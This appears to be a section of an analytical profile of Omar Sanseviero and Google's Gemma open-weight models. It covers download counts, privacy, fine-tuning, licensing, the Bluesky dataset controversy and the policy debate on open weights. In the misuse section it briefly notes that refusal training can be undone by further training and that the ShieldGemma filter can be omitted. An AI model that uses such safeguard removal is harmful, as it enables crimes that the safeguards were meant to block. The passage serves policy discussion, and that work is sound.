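Sanseviero often announced Gemma's download figures, including the 150 million that Techeconomy reported in May 2025. Gemma was then well behind Llama, which had passed 1.2 billion downloads by late April, according to All Global News' *Gemma AI Models Surpass 150 Million Downloads*. Gemma reached a billion downloads about fifteen months later, as Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in Google DeepMind's *Inside the Gemmaverse*.

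| Date | Downloads of all Gemma models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 150 million | Techeconomy |
| June 2025 | over 160 million | Sanseviero and Ballantyne |
| Early April 2026 | over 400 million | Google |
| About a week later | over 500 million | AI Engineer |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | Farabet and Lacombe |

The two download totals for April 2026 cannot both have been up to date. Sanseviero reported about 10 million downloads of Gemma 4 in its first week, far too few to raise the total by 100 million, so the launch announcement probably used an old count. Even so, downloads clearly sped up after Gemma 4, from roughly 1 million a day over the previous eleven months to nearly 4 million a day between April and August.

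Sanseviero put downloads in that first week at 10 million in the talk and 20 million in an interview, while Latent Space reported about 2 million after four or five days. Latent Space evidently used a much narrower count, because it gave Gemma 3 only 6.7 million downloads in a year, when Google was counting hundreds of millions for the family. It may have left out copies that other people had quantized or fine-tuned, which Sanseviero included.

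Google later published its own figure in *See what 3 builders are making with Gemma 4* (Eisinger, 2026), which reported more than 150 million Gemma 4 downloads by 9 June. That is an average of about 15 million a week, so either of Sanseviero's numbers is believable. The average is also consistent with his post from a few weeks after the release, which PulseAugur summarised in *Google's Gemma 4 model sees 50M downloads and 1500 community models*.

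A download means only that a server sent a file. An engineer may fetch the same model twenty times while testing, and an automated system may fetch it on every run. A company may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers. According to TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*, Google has not explained how it reached the billion or which websites it counted. Martins added that the total excludes the copies built into Android and Chrome, so it could understate Gemma's reach while overstating the number of people who chose to download it.

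Google's count of Gemma variants, which are versions made by other people, is also hard to interpret. It was "more than 100,000" in April 2026 and still over 100,000 in August, after downloads had doubled. Google does not say how many of the variants are used.

### The Qwen invitation and the sabbatical

Gemma's strongest competition by 2026 came from China. In August, five days before Google announced a billion downloads for Gemma, Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion for its Qwen models. It also claimed over 300,000 derivative models, although Hugging Face could find only 151,448 on its own site. In March, shortly before the release of Gemma 4, Sanseviero had issued a public invitation to the Qwen team, presumably hoping to recruit some of its members. It is unclear whether anyone accepted.

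On 19 November 2026 Sanseviero announced that he would begin a sabbatical the next day. He did not say how long it would last. The conference biographies that describe him as leading developer experience date from earlier in the year, so they do not show who has taken over his work.

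## His public case for open models, and the objections

Sanseviero made his case for open models mainly in the London keynote of April 2026 and in interviews that spring. He gave four reasons to use them: they keep private data private and work without a connection, people can adapt them, a familiar licence lets others build on them, and small models are becoming good enough to be useful. He did not argue separately that companies should release their weights, or that the benefits outweigh the risks. Judging by his career, he presumably believes both.

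### Privacy and offline use

In the keynote, as transcribed by AI Engineer, Sanseviero mentioned companies whose financial or legal data must not leave their own servers, and people who need AI on the subway or in an aeroplane. Meir Lador's *Agent Factory Recap* (2026) summarises an interview in which Sanseviero discussed regulated industries such as healthcare. A hospital could fine-tune Gemma on its own records and run it on an air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks.

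Running a model locally protects only what stays on the machine. Meir Lador also describes a demonstration in which Gemma planned a food tour of Seattle. Gemma ran locally but used a Google Maps server, so its searches still went to Google. An app can also upload a conversation after the model has answered. Cloud companies can promise in a contract not to keep a customer's data, and many businesses find that sufficient.

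Some organisations need privacy that doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise, and a disconnected machine can provide it. Martins and Ballantyne (2026) made a similar point at the same conference, arguing that a more intelligent hosted model does not help a customer who has to control where the model runs. The privacy argument is therefore strong for a hospital with a disconnected server and much weaker for a phone app that searches the web.

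### Quechua and the limits of adaptation

Sanseviero used Quechua, an indigenous language of Peru, where he once lived, to show how people could adapt Gemma. His point concerned the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Quechua builds long words from many parts. For example, *wasiykunapi*, "in my houses", joins the word for "house" to endings for "my", the plural and "in". A tokenizer designed mainly for English may cut the word into fragments that match none of these parts, which makes the text slower to process and harder to learn from. Gemma's tokenizer derives from Gemini's, which Google designed for many languages. Sanseviero said that fine-tuning therefore tends to work well even if the original model is weak in the language.

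He gave no results for a Quechua model, so the example was an illustration. Somewhat better evidence comes from Southeast Asia, where the group AI Singapore trains open models for the region's languages. According to Summify's *Google's Open AI Strategy*, a machine-made summary of another interview, fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 did better in Vietnamese than rivals whose original models were generally stronger.

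But a tokenizer cannot make up for a lack of text. A language with few websites and digitised books also has few examples for fine-tuning, so someone has to write or collect them. AI Engineer points out in its notes on the talk that training Gemma on more than 140 languages does not make it equally good at all of them.

Sanseviero himself has conceded that people need fine-tuning less than they used to. He discussed this with his colleague Paige Bailey at Google's I/O conference in May 2026, in an interview transcribed in FindTube's *Google DeepMind on Gemma, AI Studio & the Future of AI*. Many partners had fine-tuned Gemma 3, but they were getting the best results of any open model on their own tests from Gemma 4 without further training. If a model is good enough without fine-tuning, the freedom to change its weights is worth less, and a customer might as well rent a stronger one. Similarly,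 people once made medical and coding versions of Gemini, but the ordinary model has since overtaken them on benchmarks for those tasks.

Summify reports that he still saw a use for fine-tuning in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance. Google's MedGemma, for example, interprets chest X-rays. Gemini's history suggests that some of the advantages of fine-tuning will be temporary. They should last longest where the necessary data never reached the public web, as with a hospital's private records or a language that people speak much more than they write.

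### The licence and the pace of small models

Sanseviero considered the change to Apache 2.0 important for businesses and for countries that want AI under their own control. In the I/O interview, Bailey described a developer who had used Gemma to build a phone app that ran entirely on the device. The new licence allowed him to sell it.

A standard licence doesn't make every part of a model open. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from "Open Source AI", which by the organisation's definition also requires training code and detailed information about the data. Without Google's data, the app's developer cannot check what Gemma was trained on, or rebuild it if Google stops releasing new versions. He can still use the version he has, because Apache 2.0 grants an irrevocable copyright licence. Sanseviero claimed only that the licence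 was open, so this objection limits the scope of his argument but doesn't refute it.

As evidence that small models are improving, he cited three generations of Gemma. Their largest models grew only slightly, but each generation scored higher on Arena than the one before. He also showed ten copies of Gemma 4 drawing pictures at the same time on one laptop, but did not identify the laptop or say which size of Gemma it was running. According to Summify, he said Gemma 4 matched the best closed models of about 18 months earlier, and thought phones might run a model as powerful as Gemini 3 Pro within one or two years.

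Closed models keep improving too. Sanseviero told the London audience to use Gemini or another hosted model when they wanted the most intelligence. He also told Meir Lador that Gemini knows more about the world because it is larger.

The gap matters more for some jobs than for others. At I/O, Lacombe demonstrated a phone that could explain signs on a hiking trail, including signs in other languages. Once a small model can do that reliably, a better one adds little. But a lawyer who uses a small model to negotiate against someone with a stronger one may still be at a disadvantage, however much the small model has improved. Sanseviero's argument is persuasive for everyday tasks with a fixed standard of success, and he did not extend it to competitive ones.

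### Weights that nobody can recall

Misuse is a more serious problem for his case, because it affects whether companies should release weights at all. If Google finds someone using Gemini to plan a cyberattack, it can close the account and change the model, but it can't shut off or change a copy of Gemma on that person's laptop.

In July 2026, 32 technology companies and organisations, including Hugging Face, urged American policymakers to support open-weight models. They conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Masnick recounts in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that Google signed only some days later, after its absence had attracted attention.

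Built-in safeguards offer limited protection. Training adjusts a model's weights to make it likely to refuse to help with a crime, and further training can reverse this. The retraining need not take long, as Hugging Face's four-hour Llama 3 example suggests. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that users can often remove safeguards easily. He also cites an estimate from the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. He argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight models because otherwise China will dominate the field.

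Google's answer includes ShieldGemma, a family of models that check text and images against rules an app's developer has chosen. A homework app could use it to stop a pupil's obscene picture from reaching Gemma. But ShieldGemma is a separate model that the developer must choose to run. It helps an honest company control what its users do, but someone misusing Gemma at home can leave it out. Testing before release has a related weakness, because Google can't test every version that other people will make from its model.

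A better defence of Gemma 4 is that it adds little to the existing danger. Larger open-weight models rank above it, and someone who wanted help with hacking would probably choose one of those. But this defence weakens if Sanseviero is right about the future of small models. The privacy that attracts hospitals would also help criminals, who could run the equivalent of Gemini 3 Pro on a phone with nobody monitoring them and only the safeguards they had left in place.

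The companies behind the July statement argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent teams can find and fix weaknesses. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) cite the record of open-source software, which they call safe and secure. The comparison is only partly apt. Software users usually want bug fixes, but people who prefer a dangerous version of a model will keep their copies after a safer one is released.

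The two sides are closer than the argument over bans suggests. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic, which has not released an open-weight model, calls such models "a public good" if they lack dangerous capabilities, and denies that his company ever sought a ban. The two sides still disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous to release. Gemma 4 is fairly easy to defend on safety grounds because stronger models are already available. Defending a much more capable successor would require a new argument, which Sanseviero has not offered.

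### Collaborators, competitors and Gemini

Sanseviero told DX.Tips that Hugging Face saw itself as "the Switzerland" of machine learning and wanted the whole community to "grow the pie". The company gave computing power and unconditional grants to outside developers, including EleutherAI, an open research group. It also helped maintain other people's libraries, such as bitsandbytes, which programmers use for quantization. The implied rule was to avoid competing with collaborators, but Hugging Face did not follow it perfectly. Its software for serving language models, TGI, did much the same job as vLLM, an independent project.

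Neutrality is harder at Google, which has its own models to promote. Sanseviero kept the part of the approach that still fitted, supporting the tools people already use even where Google has an alternative. When the interviewer at I/O asked about competition from Chinese and European laboratories, he and Bailey replied that Google measures itself against its own work and that the world is better off with more open models.

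Google also sells access to Gemini, so it has a commercial reason to keep its best models closed. Sanseviero's colleagues presented Gemini and Gemma as complementary. Martins and Ballantyne recommended Gemini as the strongest and easiest place to start, and Gemma for customers who need control. Bailey imagined an AI agent that divides a job into 50 steps, giving 30 to Gemma, 10 to ordinary software and the hardest 10 to Gemini. Customers would save money on most of the steps and still pay Google for the ones Gemini handled.

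This arrangement depends on Gemma staying small. Its sizes are convenient for people with ordinary computers, which is the reason Sanseviero gave for them. They also leave Google with a much stronger product than Gemma to sell, although he did not give that as a reason.

Asked at I/O how his thinking had changed since Hugging Face, he said Google can put models directly into Android and Chrome, where they reach millions of people who would never download one from Hugging Face. Gemini Nano, the model in those products, builds on Gemma. *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) says Google designed Gemma 3n's architecture partly to improve Nano, so Google's work on open models directly benefits its own products.

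That answers the question of reach well, but it addresses only part of his case for openness. Someone who uses Nano in Chrome can get an answer without sending the question to a server, but they don't get weights to fine-tune for Quechua or a licence to build a business on them.

### The Bluesky dataset

Adapting models also requires data, and a dispute in late 2024 showed how strongly people can object to providing it. On 26 November, shortly before Sanseviero joined Google, his former colleague Daniel van Strien uploaded a dataset of one million Bluesky posts to the Hub. Bluesky is a social network that makes its public posts available as a continuous feed. According to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024), each post came with its author's account identifier, so the posts were not anonymous.

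Van Strien meant the collection for machine-learning research. Yan notes in *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* that its description prohibited uses such as building bots and extracting personal information. Many users were angry that nobody had asked them. Some were artists who did not want AI companies to train on their work. Others posted adult material and may have worried that they could no longer delete it everywhere. Yan, who sympathised with van Strien, estimated that these two groups made up only 10 to 20 per cent of the critics.

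Defenders replied, correctly, that the posts were already public, but a person can write for anyone to read without agreeing to appear in a training set. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* makes this case and argues that the upload violated the community's norms even if it broke no law. Neil Brown, a lawyer quoted in 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*, rejected the idea that European privacy law treats public information as "fair game", but said that whether the law applied at all depended on the circumstances. Researchers had earlier published a much larger collection of 235 million posts, but they had anonymised it and told people how to ask for removal, so the precedent supports the critics at least as much as it supports van Strien.

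He took the dataset down within about 12 hours, after 404 Media reported on it. In his apology he wrote that his approach had "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection". By then he had received a great deal of abuse, including death threats, and Sanseviero defended him against it. This does not establish what Sanseviero thought about consent, because he could have objected to the threats and still thought the dataset was a mistake.

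Soon after the dataset was removed, other people uploaded larger ones, some to mock the critics. The largest held 298 million posts. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, praised van Strien's response and called for informed consent to become "a real thing".

### Risk and regulation

Sanseviero has no known public position on catastrophic risk from AI, on regulation, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He did not discuss these subjects in the London keynote, the I/O interview or the DX.Tips interview. While he worked at Hugging Face, the company joined Mozilla and EleutherAI in commenting on SB 1047, a California bill about severe harms from large AI models (Mozilla 2024). Google later signed the July 2026 statement, but neither action is evidence of his own opinion. The Constitutional AI post he co-wrote shows a practical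 interest in making open models refuse harmful requests, but it does not show what he thinks governments should do.
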